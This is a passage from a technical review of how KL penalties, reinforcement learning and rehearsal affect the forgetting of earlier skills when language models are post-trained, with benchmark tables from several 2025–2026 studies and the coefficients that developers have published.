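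| Trained on | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chat performance followed the same pattern. Llama's win rate against GPT-4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval was 41.6% at the start, zero after supervised training on Countdown, and 42.0% after GRPO.

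Supervised training also did much better when its data was nearly on-policy. When the model wrote new answers at the start of every pass and trained on the correct ones, it matched or beat standard supervised training on the new task, with little or no forgetting. The two methods used the same update rule and differed only in how recently the samples had been generated.

Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which the ideal policy was two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. They measured how much of the old curve the trained policy still covered. A policy with a single bell curve had to move away from the old curve to reach the new one. It lost 0.64 of the overlap under forward KL, which corresponds to supervised training, and 0.70 under reverse KL, which corresponds to reinforcement learning. A policy with two curves lost 0.12 under forward KL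 and kept the old curve largely intact under reverse KL, a contrast that Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan later proved. Reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new target was further away, so reinforcement learning may be less safe for a task very unlike anything the model can do.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, instead attribute the reduced forgetting to GRPO skipping uninformative examples. If every reply to a prompt is right, or every one is wrong, the rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update, while supervised training pushes the model towards the given answer regardless. Chen and colleagues object that REINFORCE, which doesn't compare replies, also forgot little, with drops of 7.7, −0.1 and −0.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B. But with rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE also makes no update when every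 reply is wrong. The objection therefore only rules out the part of the explanation about prompts where every reply is right. Skipping prompts where every reply is wrong could still be part of why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

### Taking the penalty away

These studies also include two direct tests of the penalty. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with β = 0.05 and with β = 0. Gains and drops were similar with both settings for every model and task except the Llama models trained on IFEval. They conclude that the penalty doesn't explain why reinforcement learning causes little forgetting.

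Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images and text, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. Supervised training finished an average of 10.4 points below the best accuracy it had reached on each task, while GRPO with β = 0.01 finished 2.3 points below. Part of this gap comes from how much each method changed the model. The supervised runs used ten times the learning rate and learned one task, questions about pathology images, far better (62.2% against 41.3%).

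Removing the penalty from GRPO lowered the average over the seven tasks only slightly, from 60.0% to 59.5%. Without it, however, training on the later tasks was so unstable that Lai and colleagues had to restart from the previous task's checkpoint several times. They therefore conclude that the penalty mainly keeps training stable.

The researchers' results on general benchmarks look more favorable to the penalty. MMMU has college-level questions with images, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and POPE asks whether a given object appears in a picture. They ran each benchmark with two prompts, one that asked for reasoning first and one that asked for a direct answer.

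| Test | Before | GRPO, β = 0.01 | GRPO, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, with reasoning | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMMU, direct | 48.7 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, with reasoning | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, direct | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.3 |
| POPE, with reasoning | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| POPE, direct | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

No score fell below its starting value with the penalty, but two did without it, including POPE with reasoning, which lost 12.4 points. The same unpenalised model gained 5.4 points on POPE when it answered directly, so it could still recognise the objects, but its reasoning about them had deteriorated and led it to report things that weren't there. This is some of the better evidence that the penalty protects a skill outside the training tasks, but it is only one comparison. The unpenalised model also came from restarted runs, so training instability may account for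 the damage.

### Where the relationship weakens

Chen and colleagues tested the forgetting law in their own runs and found a Pearson correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting, pooled over models, methods and tasks, which gives a linear fit an R² of about 0.27. Their results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B show why the fit is so much weaker than in *RL's Razor*. Each cell gives the forward KL on the new task, then the average drop on other tasks in points.

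| Method | Trained on IFEval | Trained on MMLU | Trained on Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-SFT | 25.0, drop 3.0 | 3.0, drop 14.0 | 896.1, drop 19.5 |
| Supervised | 47.8, drop 6.2 | 9.2, drop 11.9 | 846.6, drop 29.5 |
| GRPO | 1.5, drop 0.6 | 0.4, drop 0.5 | 34.9, drop 0.9 |

Within each column, GRPO has by far the smallest KL and the smallest drop. Across columns, a smaller KL does not reliably go with a smaller drop. GRPO on Countdown lost under a point at a KL of 34.9, while Self-SFT on MMLU lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0. Replies to Countdown puzzles may be longer, which would raise a KL summed over tokens, but a developer who had set a KL limit on one task would still have learned little about the right limit for another.

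KL also doesn't reliably predict which of the two supervised methods forgets more. Chen and colleagues report the same measurements for Llama-3.2-1B, which makes six pairs of Self-SFT and supervised runs in all. In four of the six, the model with the higher KL forgot less. The overall correlation therefore comes largely from the gap between GRPO and the other methods, and any other property that separates GRPO from supervised training would also correlate with forgetting.

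*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the law only on supervised training. The study fine-tuned chat models on documents and measured forgetting on IFEval and a set of hard mathematics problems. For invented news stories, all four correlations between forgetting and KL were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. For biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, from −0.40 to −0.55. Each correlation comes from only six runs, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from chance, so the results fail to confirm the law rather than refute it.

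It also found that models tended to lose more of the skills that post-training had improved more. After training on the news stories, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 49.9% to 24.5% on the mathematics problems, but only from 30.3% to 28.4% on GPQA's science questions. Post-training had greatly improved its mathematics score and hardly improved its GPQA score. Across tasks, the gain from post-training correlated with the later loss at 0.83 or more in three of the four models, and at 0.56 in Qwen3-8B. A single KL figure for the new task can't show which skills a model will lose.

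Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty with β = 0.1 to the fine-tuning loss. After fine-tuning on the same news stories, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 36.2% on mathematics, compared with 37.2% before training and 23.9% without the penalty. With the same β, the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 27.6%, compared with 24.5% without the penalty.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* used the same model, chemistry data set and old benchmarks as *RL's Razor*, but found the opposite ranking by KL. The outputs of its reinforcement-learning model drifted further from the base model than those of its supervised model, yet the reinforcement-learning model kept more prior skill. Unlike *RL's Razor*, it measured KL on prompts for the old tasks and started reinforcement learning from the supervised model instead of the base model. Even so, prompts for the old tasks ought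 to be the best place to measure drift. The result fits the earlier point that KL limits how much skill a model can lose but doesn't determine how much it does lose, since some changes to a model's answers are harmless.

### Drift in later rounds of training

Developers often fine-tune a model again after RLHF, and it may then lose some of what RLHF taught it. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues used GRPO to teach Mistral and four Qwen2.5 models, of 3 to 32 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K's school math problems, varying the learning rate and training length, and measured the KL from the safety-trained model.

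Both the safety reward and a separate helpfulness reward fell as the KL per token grew, though they fell less in larger models. Helpfulness nearly collapsed in every model at around 0.3 nats per token, but most of the fine-tuning recipes stayed below that level. Over a 500-token reply, 0.3 nats per token adds up to 150 nats, so the total KL can evidently grow large before a model's general quality fails.

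The finding about size doesn't quite match *RL's Razor*, where supervised training of Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave the same trade-off at every size. Both results could hold, because the two papers put different quantities on the horizontal axis. A larger model might lose less at a given KL and still need more KL to reach the same accuracy on the new task.

The study also shows that the curve depends on the starting model. Its own method, FRPO, trains a policy to keep its reward even after someone else has pushed it some distance in KL. In place of the average reward, it maximises

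−λ · log E[ exp(−r/λ) ] − β · KL( π || π_ref )

where a smaller λ puts more weight on the worst replies. For large λ, the first term is roughly the average reward minus its variance divided by 2λ, so the method favours policies that succeed consistently. Consistency matters because drift can do more damage to an unreliable skill. If a model gets a type of question right 99% of the time, a reverse KL of 0.01 nats can cost it at most about 1.7 points. If it is right 73% of the time, the same KL can cost 6.4 points.

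Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models on mathematics and then fine-tuned them on code. Before the code training, the GRPO model and the FRPO model with λ = 2 both scored 73.0% on the MATH500 test. Afterward, the GRPO model scored 42.3% and the FRPO model 64.5%, while their coding scores were almost the same. In the safety experiments, GRPO's reward was higher than that of the FRPO models at the same KL when the KL was small, but fell below it as the KL grew.

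In the paper's experiment, within the range of β that kept the model helpful, a smaller β during FRPO's safety training produced a policy that kept its safety better in later fine-tuning. Staying very close to the reference apparently left too little room to find a robust solution. A strong penalty may therefore protect the skills a model had before RLHF but make what it learns during RLHF easier to lose. The experiment tested only FRPO, so ordinary RLHF may behave differently.

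### From the correlation to the penalty

Across these studies, low KL usually goes with low forgetting, and the oracle labels suggest that the link is partly causal. But these results don't show that adding a KL penalty to RLHF will preserve a model's skills, because the language-model runs in *RL's Razor* had no penalty. Their low KL came from training on the model's own samples, with rewards that only checked correctness. The two ablations suggest that a penalty would have little drift to remove in such runs.

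RLHF with a learned reward model can damage existing skills much more, even though it also trains on the model's own samples. Çağatan and colleagues' unpenalised runs lost 9.8 points on average, and InstructGPT's PPO lost far more on translation. I would expect a penalty to have more forgetting to prevent there. None of the studies in this group plots forgetting on old benchmarks against KL for that kind of training, so the evidence is thinnest for the case the penalty was designed for.

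The direction of the KL may matter too. The law uses forward KL, while the usual penalty uses reverse KL. The two predicted forgetting almost equally well in the toy problem, but that network had only ten possible outputs, and its first training had spread probability fairly evenly over the correct ones. A language model has many rare behaviours, and reverse KL barely increases when the model loses them, so the two directions could differ more in how well they predict forgetting there.

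The old and new tasks in these experiments are also fairly similar. Chemistry questions and MMLU are both English exam questions, and most of the other benchmarks use short English prompts. The link between KL and forgetting may hold only because the prompts are alike, which is the condition Luo and colleagues set for using KL on new prompts as a proxy for KL on old ones. Neither *RL's Razor* nor *Retaining by Doing* tested translation as an old skill, though InstructGPT's drop in performance there was among its largest.

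## Experiments that change the penalty's direction, strength or prompts

A low KL usually goes with little forgetting, but developers can't set the KL directly. They choose the direction of KL to penalize, the size of β, and the prompts on which the KL is measured. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 change one or more of these choices and test what the model can still do afterwards. Most of them train on tasks where a program marks each reply right or wrong. These runs have no learned reward model for the policy to exploit, so they test how well the penalty preserves skills but reveal little about its original purpose of limiting such exploitation. One of the four also trains on chat with a learned reward model, which is much closer to RLHF.

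### Forward KL in place of reverse KL

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from the BIRD data set to write SQL database queries. They tested the model on other BIRD questions, on Spider (a separate collection of SQL questions from different domains), and on six mathematics benchmarks.

One run used GRPO without a KL penalty. Another used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also has no penalty and allows larger updates. A third added the usual reverse KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to DAPO's settings.

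Li and colleagues' own method first has the starting model answer each of the 8,958 training questions eight times. The 2,248 questions it gets right at least six times form a "mastered" set. Reinforcement learning then uses only the other 6,710 questions, with no penalty, while a forward KL penalty on the mastered questions keeps the policy close to the starting model.

Minimising forward KL to a frozen reference amounts to supervised training on text that the reference wrote. Li and colleagues store one correct reply for each mastered question and describe the method as rehearsal. The method also saves memory, because training doesn't require a copy of the reference.

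The table gives percentages. For rows with several attempts, a question counts as solved if at least one attempt is right. The mathematics row averages the six benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem depending on the benchmark.

| Test | Before | GRPO, no penalty | DAPO, no penalty | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, 1 attempt | 42.4 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| BIRD, 16 attempts | 75.0 | 67.7 | 69.0 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
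| Spider, 1 attempt | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.0 | 77.4 |
| Spider, 16 attempts | 93.2 | 80.6 | 76.7 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics, 8–64 attempts | 60.4 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 48.5 | 61.0 |

Every method learned the new task about equally well. Reverse KL scored higher than DAPO, which uses the same settings, on both SQL tests with 16 attempts, but it did worse on mathematics than training with no penalty. Forward KL preserved the full mathematics score, although both penalties covered only SQL questions.

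Several of the mathematics benchmarks are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop from 40.0% to 23.3% under reverse KL amounts to five problems. The models still rank in the same order on the larger benchmarks. On MATH500, the starting model solved 81.2% of problems, the forward KL model 80.8% and the reverse KL model 70.8%.

### How much of the 85% is forgetting

Li and colleagues also checked how many of the questions solved by the starting model within eight attempts were still solved by the trained models. They report that models trained with reverse KL or with no penalty answered only about 85% of these questions. The reverse KL models answered a larger share on BIRD, their training data, but only about the same share as GRPO on Spider.

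A figure of 85% sounds like a loss of 15%, but the starting model wouldn't score 100% on this test either. It solves some questions only occasionally, and might miss them the next time. The published scores are enough to estimate how often this happens. Sixteen attempts are two sets of eight, so the chance of solving a question in both sets is

2 × (score with 8 attempts) − (score with 16 attempts)

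For BIRD this is 2 × 68.8 − 75.0 = 62.6%. Dividing that by 68.8% gives 91%, the share of previously solved questions that the unchanged model would solve again. The same calculation gives 97% for Spider. So on BIRD, more than half of the apparent loss would have occurred without training. On Spider, a keep rate of 85% would mean a real loss of about 12 points.

### Direction or prompts?

A developer can't tell from the comparison between reverse and forward KL whether the direction or the choice of questions made the difference. The reverse KL penalty covered all the training questions, while the forward KL penalty covered only the mastered ones, and the forward KL run also left those questions out of reinforcement learning.

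A further set of runs helps to separate them. The α-divergences are a family of measures that runs from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. Li and colleagues tried three of them on the mastered questions only, with the same coefficient of 0.01 as for forward KL. For a stored reply, let u be the policy's probability divided by the starting model's. The penalty then pulls the reply's log probability upwards with a strength of

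( u^(1−α) − u ) / α

The pull on a reply always has strength 1 under forward KL, as Li and colleagues implement it, but under the others it weakens as the policy becomes less likely to produce the reply. The third column of the table shows the pull on a reply whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value.

| Penalty | Questions it covers | Pull at u = 0.01 | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
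|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | all | – | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| α = 0.2 | mastered | 0.08 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| α = 0.5 | mastered | 0.18 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| α = 0.8 | mastered | 0.49 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Forward KL | mastered | 1 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On Spider, scores rise steadily as the penalty gets closer to forward KL, and the choice of questions doesn't seem to matter. On mathematics, most of the improvement over reverse KL already appears at α = 0.2, which is still close to reverse KL. About three quarters of the 12.5-point gap between the top and bottom rows could therefore come from something other than the direction, such as leaving mastered questions out of reinforcement learning or computing the penalty on stored replies instead of new ones.

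Li and colleagues also tested a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two policies with their average. When this penalty covered only the 692 questions that the starting model answered correctly in all eight attempts, the trained model solved 61.4% of BIRD questions in one attempt and 87.2% of Spider questions within 16. When both the penalty and reinforcement learning covered all 8,958 questions, the Spider score rose to 90.3%, but the BIRD score fell to 57.4%, below that of GRPO with no penalty.

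The results also depend on the model. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 65.4 to 68.0 with both DAPO and reverse KL, and to 70.4 with forward KL, so reverse KL did no harm in that case. A 32-billion-parameter model that already specialised in SQL lost at most two points on Spider with 16 attempts, even without a penalty, so there was little loss for a penalty to prevent.

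### Learning chat after mathematics

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* reports the experiment most like RLHF. The experiment first used GRPO to train Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, then trained them further on general chat prompts, where a learned reward model scored their replies. As a check, a separate language model rated 240 replies without seeing the reward model's scores. Excluding ties, the two models agreed on which of two replies was better in 74.8% of comparisons.

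With no penalty, the chat stage cut the smallest model's average accuracy over three mathematics tests from 45.9% to 4.1%, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's from 58.6% to 35.0%, and the largest model's from 69.8% to 56.0%. Forgetting therefore decreased with model size, unlike in InstructGPT, where the largest model usually lost the most. The losses are also far larger than in most of the experiments that *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* report for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. This fits the suspicion that training against a learned reward model does more harm, though the chat prompts and the long chat stage could also explain the difference.

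After the mathematics stage of this study, the researchers picked 512 prompts at random from the mathematics training set. Each update in the chat stage combined 64 chat prompts with a small batch of these old prompts, and the code computed the KL penalty only on the old ones. The method called "full reverse KL" therefore penalizes KL on the prior task. The study did not test the usual RLHF penalty, which is computed on the chat prompts.

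### Penalising only the correct replies

The paper's own method, CoKL, compares the policy with the reference only among correct replies and lets the reward change how often the policy is right.

In practice, the reference answers each stored prompt eight times before the chat stage begins. The code drops prompts that it never solved and keeps the correct replies to the rest. During training, each CoKL update does two things:

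- It raises the log probability of the reference's correct replies.
- It lowers the log probability of the correct replies that the current policy produces for the same prompt.

Suppose the reference has two correct ways to solve a problem and uses method A twice as often as method B, while the policy now uses them equally often. Raising the probability of the reference's replies pushes A up by 2/3 and B up by 1/3. Lowering the probability of the policy's own replies pushes each down by 1/2. The net push is +1/6 on A and −1/6 on B, so the update moves the policy back toward the old ratio without changing the total probability of correct replies. Once the ratio is back to 2 to 1, the upward and downward pushes cancel.

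If none of the policy's eight new replies is correct, CoKL has no reply whose probability it should lower, so it becomes plain supervised training on the old correct replies. This pushes the policy back towards solving the problem. All eight replies were wrong in 16% of cases for the smallest model and 3% for the largest.

The table shows raw scores. The chat scores come from the reward model and have no natural limits, so they are comparable only within a row.

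| Model and test | Before chat | No penalty | Full reverse KL | Full forward KL | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, mathematics (%) | 45.9 | 4.1 | 34.4 | 35.8 | 36.4 |
| 1.7 billion, mathematics (%) | 58.6 | 35.0 | 41.2 | 52.1 | 52.5 |
| 4 billion, mathematics (%) | 69.8 | 56.0 | 23.6 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| 0.6 billion, chat reward | −12.9 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| 1.7 billion, chat reward | −8.9 | 37.5 | 38.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 |
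| 4 billion, chat reward | −5.1 | 49.1 | 37.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |

Forward and reverse KL both prevented most of the damage at 0.6 billion parameters. At 1.7 billion, forward KL reduced the loss in mathematics from 23.5 points to 6.5, while reverse KL reduced it only to 17.3. At 4 billion, forward KL roughly halved the loss, but the model with reverse KL ended 32 points below the one with no penalty.

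The researchers report their main results on a different scale, where the model with no penalty scores 0 and full retention scores 100. From the smallest model to the largest, full reverse KL scored 68, 26 and −340, and full forward KL scored 71, 73 and 45. The −340 exaggerates the failure because the two ends of the scale are close together for the largest model. On MATH500, for example, that model scored 91.4% before the chat stage and 85.9% after it with no penalty, so 5.5 points became 100 units and the reverse KL model's 48.5% became −685. The failure was still real, since in raw terms the reverse KL model lost 46 points, over three times the loss with no penalty.

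This result may not hold for reverse KL in general. The researchers tuned the coefficients only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, then used the same values at every size. For forward KL they tried 0.1, 1 and 10, and chose 1. For reverse KL they tried 0.001, 0.01 and 1, and chose 0.001, the smallest value they tried, so a smaller one might have done better. With reverse KL, the 4-billion-parameter model ended worse at both mathematics and chat than the version with no penalty. That looks more like an unstable run than a penalty that was too weak, which would have left the two versions close to each other.

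CoKL's advantage over full forward KL was almost entirely in chat. Its chat reward was 6.9, 1.5 and 1.2 higher at the three model sizes, while its mathematics scores were within 0.7 points of forward KL's at every size. At 1.7 billion parameters, CoKL's retention came almost entirely from the part of the penalty that raises the probability of old correct replies. Removing that part lowered retention from 75 to 4 on a scale of 0 to 100, nearly the same as with no penalty. Removing the other part lowered it only to 73.

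Rehearsal takes more computing time. The first training step of the smallest model took 205 seconds without a penalty and between 293 and 323 seconds with one, mainly because the model processes long mathematics replies as well as chat.

### The usual penalty over a sequence of tasks

Luo and colleagues tested the more familiar setup, a reverse KL penalty on the current task's prompts. They trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence: questions from medical textbooks, navigation, visual mathematics, puzzles, and financial charts. The reference for each new task was the model trained on the previous one. They chose data sets from 2025, arguing that older ones, such as those Lai and colleagues used, may have appeared in the model's pretraining data and so be easier to retain.

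They report the average accuracy on each task straight after training on it, and the average over all five tasks at the end.

| Model | Penalty | Straight after each task | At the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | none | 55.90 | 44.29 | 11.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | current-task KL | 48.82 | 42.32 | 6.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | none | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | current-task KL | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |

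The penalty improved the final score at 4 billion parameters but worsened it at 2 billion. Luo and colleagues conclude that it limits learning without reliably improving retention. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model using GRPO without a penalty, and its score fell from 66.06% to 56.56%. They report no result with the penalty at that size.

The penalty looks better in the last column, where the fall was over 40% smaller with it at one model size and 40% smaller at the other. But a model that learns less also has less to forget. On navigation, the clearest case, the penalty made the smaller model's score fall less but end lower. By the end of the sequence, the score had fallen from 54.8% to 17.1% without the penalty and from 25.9% to 4.4% with it.

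Navigation also accounts for nearly all of the difference in the final averages. At 4 billion parameters, the model with the penalty ended at 32.7% on navigation and the one without it at 15.3%, which accounts for 3.5 of the 3.7 points by which the penalty raised the average. At 2 billion parameters, the model without the penalty ended higher on navigation. On the other four tasks, the penalty raised the average final score by 0.3 points for the larger model and 0.7 for the smaller, differences that could easily come from chance in training.

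Luo and colleagues' method, CPO, has no KL term and instead protects the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, as a stand-in for the KL on those tasks. Over the same sequence, CPO's final scores were 53.8%, 67.3% and 67.5% for the models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 49.9%, 55.9% and 55.6% for GSPO, a GRPO variant with no KL term. At the two larger sizes, CPO learned the new tasks almost exactly as well as GSPO did, so its advantage came from forgetting less. When the researchers protected randomly chosen weights instead, the final score at 4 billion parameters was only 56.2%. The KL on earlier tasks' prompts was also much lower with CPO than with GSPO.

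### General skills after the sequence

Luo and colleagues then ran 11 standard benchmarks not used in training, covering visual mathematics, everyday photographs, documents, charts and counting objects. The table gives the average score.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, no penalty | GSPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 50.1 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 59.5 | 53.1 | 50.9 | 64.3 |
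| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.7 | 55.0 | 53.7 | 65.0 |

GRPO without a penalty lost 5 to 6 points on average at every model size. At 4 billion parameters, it rose from 56.9 to 65.1 on the visual mathematics test MathVista, but fell from 65.0 to 54.8 on reading documents and from 68.2 to 47.6 on questions about real-world photographs. CPO gained on average, but it also fell on the photograph questions, to 49.4.

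A KL penalty to the original model might be expected to protect these skills, but the benchmark results don't include the runs with the current-task KL. The reference also changes with each task in a sequence like this, so the penalty, like the resets described earlier, can't restore what previous stages removed.

### Stronger and weaker penalties

The penalty's strength is the easiest thing to vary, and changing it mostly trades retention of old skills against learning of new ones. In Li and colleagues' SQL runs, a reverse KL coefficient above 0.02 left the model no better at the new task than DAPO did, so they used 0.01. In the chat experiment, a CoKL coefficient of 10 held back learning of chat, and one of 0.1 weakened retention of mathematics. Doubling the number of old prompts per update from 8 to 16 improved mathematics substantially and barely affected chat, so it may be a better option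 than raising the coefficient.

A stronger penalty also can't make up for a reward that favors the wrong behavior. *Where to Look* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model that is shown a picture taken in a simulated building and must walk and turn until it sees the same view. An attempt succeeds only if the model stops in exactly the right place, facing the right way. After supervised training on an expert program's routes, with written reasoning for each step, the model succeeded in 24.8% of 500 test tasks.

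The researchers then trained it with GRPO on single steps taken out of context, rewarding it for choosing the same action as the expert. Its success rate on whole tasks fell to 15.0% with the stronger penalty (β = 0.05) and 9.4% with the weaker one (β = 0.01), or about 60% and 38% of its earlier rate.

Small changes at each step can produce losses of this size because a route needs many correct actions in a row. On a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right 87% of the time succeeds about 25% of the time. At 83% per step the success rate is about 16%, and at 79% it is about 9%. A penalty computed one step at a time may therefore stay small while the chance of finishing the whole route falls by more than half. The same could happen in RLHF to any skill that depends on a long chain of steps, such as writing a proof or a large program.

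When the researchers instead rewarded complete routes in the live simulation, starting from a better supervised model, success rose slightly, from 50.8% to 51.4%. The match between the reward and the task evidently mattered more than β. Unlike the other three studies, this one measured only the task the training was meant to improve, so it shows how a penalty slows the loss of recently learned behaviour but not how it affects older, unrelated skills.

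### Which change helped most

Rehearsing the old model's replies made the largest difference. In the chat experiment, forward KL on 512 old mathematics prompts saved 32, 17 and 6 points of accuracy for the smallest, middle and largest models. The usual penalty, reverse KL on the current task's prompts, moved the final scores in Luo and colleagues' sequence by a few points in either direction. The gap is wide, though the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable because the experiments use different models and tasks.

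Both studies that compare directions found that forward KL preserves existing skills better than reverse KL, and both applied forward KL to stored replies that the old model had written. Their penalty is similar to the pretraining mix in InstructGPT, which also added supervised training on old material to reinforcement learning, but InstructGPT used text from the internet and these studies used the model's own answers. The advantage of forward KL may come largely from showing the model old answers again, including ones it has stopped giving, rather than from the direction itself. Reverse KL can't do this because it is computed only on what the policy currently writes.

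The studies disagree about whether the old answers have to come from the skill that needs protecting. Luo and colleagues' analysis implies that they do, unless the old and new tasks are alike. Yet Li and colleagues rehearsed only SQL and preserved the model's mathematics score. Their mathematics tests allowed many attempts per problem, which rewards varied answers. Rehearsing SQL might have preserved a general tendency to vary answers without protecting anything specific to mathematics. Single-attempt mathematics scores after the SQL training would help to settle this, but Li and colleagues report those only for models trained on mathematics.

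For RLHF, the most useful finding is that rehearsal works without checkable answers. In the chat experiment, full forward KL used all of the old model's replies, right or wrong, and its mathematics scores were within about a point of a version that used only correct ones. A developer could do the same with translation or summarising, where no program can mark the answers. CoKL is harder to transfer because it requires knowing which of the current policy's replies are correct. Its designers suggest using a cut-off score when the reward is a continuous number. In RLHF, the reward model's scores would then determine which old behaviour counts as worth keeping, so its mistakes would affect the penalty as well as the reward.

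## What developers of released models do and report

Most of the experiments covered so far trained small models on one or two tasks. Organisations that release models train on much broader data, and a few of them publish their training methods. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2022 for the RLHF runs described earlier. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar account for a Chinese chat service.

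Later recipes are mostly for training reasoning, where an automatic check often replaces the reward model. They include *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a large Chinese model for coding and agent work. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings of the TMax recipe mentioned earlier.

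### Published coefficients

| Model | Date | β | Reference | KL form | Old skills tested before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 0.02 | SFT model | reverse, in the reward | yes, with clear losses |
| Anthropic's assistant | 2022 | 0.001 | initial policy | reverse, in the reward | yes, mostly gains in large models |
| ChatGLM-32B | 2024 | not published | SFT model | reverse, in the reward | eight kinds of Chinese question |
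| Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO | March 2025 | 0 | none | none | mathematics only |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | December 2025 | 0 | none | none | yes, 17 benchmarks |
| GLM-5, reasoning stage | February 2026 | 0 | none | none | losses described in general terms |
| TMax-9B | June 2026 | 0 | none | none | mathematics and software repair |

Some recent recipes keep a KL penalty. *Bielik v3 Small* (2025) used GRPO with β = 0.001 and the low-variance k3 estimator in the loss. DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO in 2024, also penalised the KL to a reference such as the SFT checkpoint, according to *Target Policy Optimization* (2026).

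*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a newer Allen Institute model trained without reinforcement learning. Its preliminary assistant version went through supervised training and then DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a reward model. DPO compares the policy's probabilities with those of a frozen copy, so its own β acts as an implicit KL penalty. Olmo 3 also went through DPO before reinforcement learning, so its β of zero applies only to the last stage of its training.

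The "β = 2" in the GLM-5 settings is a bound in a filter, not the coefficient of a KL penalty. The software that generates replies and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the filter excludes a token if one probability is more than twice the other.

### What ChatGLM lost during RLHF

ChatGLM-RLHF is now history, but Hou and colleagues gave an unusually specific account of skills that disappeared despite a KL penalty. They trained models of 6 and 32 billion parameters with PPO against a reward model fitted to 221,866 human comparisons. The reward for a reply y was

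r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

where y_ref is a reply to the same prompt that they generated in advance. Subtracting its score corrects for prompts on which the reward model scores everything high or everything low.

After supervised training, the model called itself ChatGLM when asked "who are you?" After RLHF, it called itself "an AI assistant". It also began to produce invalid JSON, which can break applications that read this structured text format. Hou and colleagues named the problem capability forgetting and suggested two causes. The supervised and RLHF data covered different abilities, and the reward model may not have detected such small details. The second cause is plausible, because the larger reward model matched human preferences on only about 65% of test comparisons.

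The way Hou and colleagues selected prompts may have made the first cause worse. The model wrote several replies to each candidate prompt, and they dropped the prompt if the rewards barely differed, because there was little to learn from it. This filter would likely remove a question like "who are you?", which the SFT model presumably answered in nearly the same way every time, and the KL penalty would then never be applied to it. Prompts that the model already answers consistently often involve the skills a developer would most like to keep.

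To address this, the developers kept the KL penalty and added a second term to the training objective, next-token training on a small set of human-written replies for particular tasks. This resembles InstructGPT's pretraining mix but uses demonstrations instead of internet text. Its weakness is that someone has to know which behaviours to protect. Developers who have noticed the JSON failure can add JSON examples, but they can't do the same for skills they don't know the model has lost.

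Hou and colleagues concluded that the added loss can reduce forgetting, but their ablations don't test this. In one, they trained the 32-billion-parameter model with and without the baseline reply, under the same settings. Reward rose similarly in both runs, but the estimated KL rose much less without the baseline, so here too the same penalty allowed quite different amounts of drift.

They also scored the models on AlignBench, 683 open-ended Chinese questions that GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10.

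| Category | 6B, SFT | 6B, PPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 4.80 | 5.93 | 7.47 | 7.27 |
| Advanced Chinese | 5.17 | 5.08 | 6.62 | 6.97 |
| Basic language tasks | 5.21 | 5.28 | 6.53 | 7.06 |
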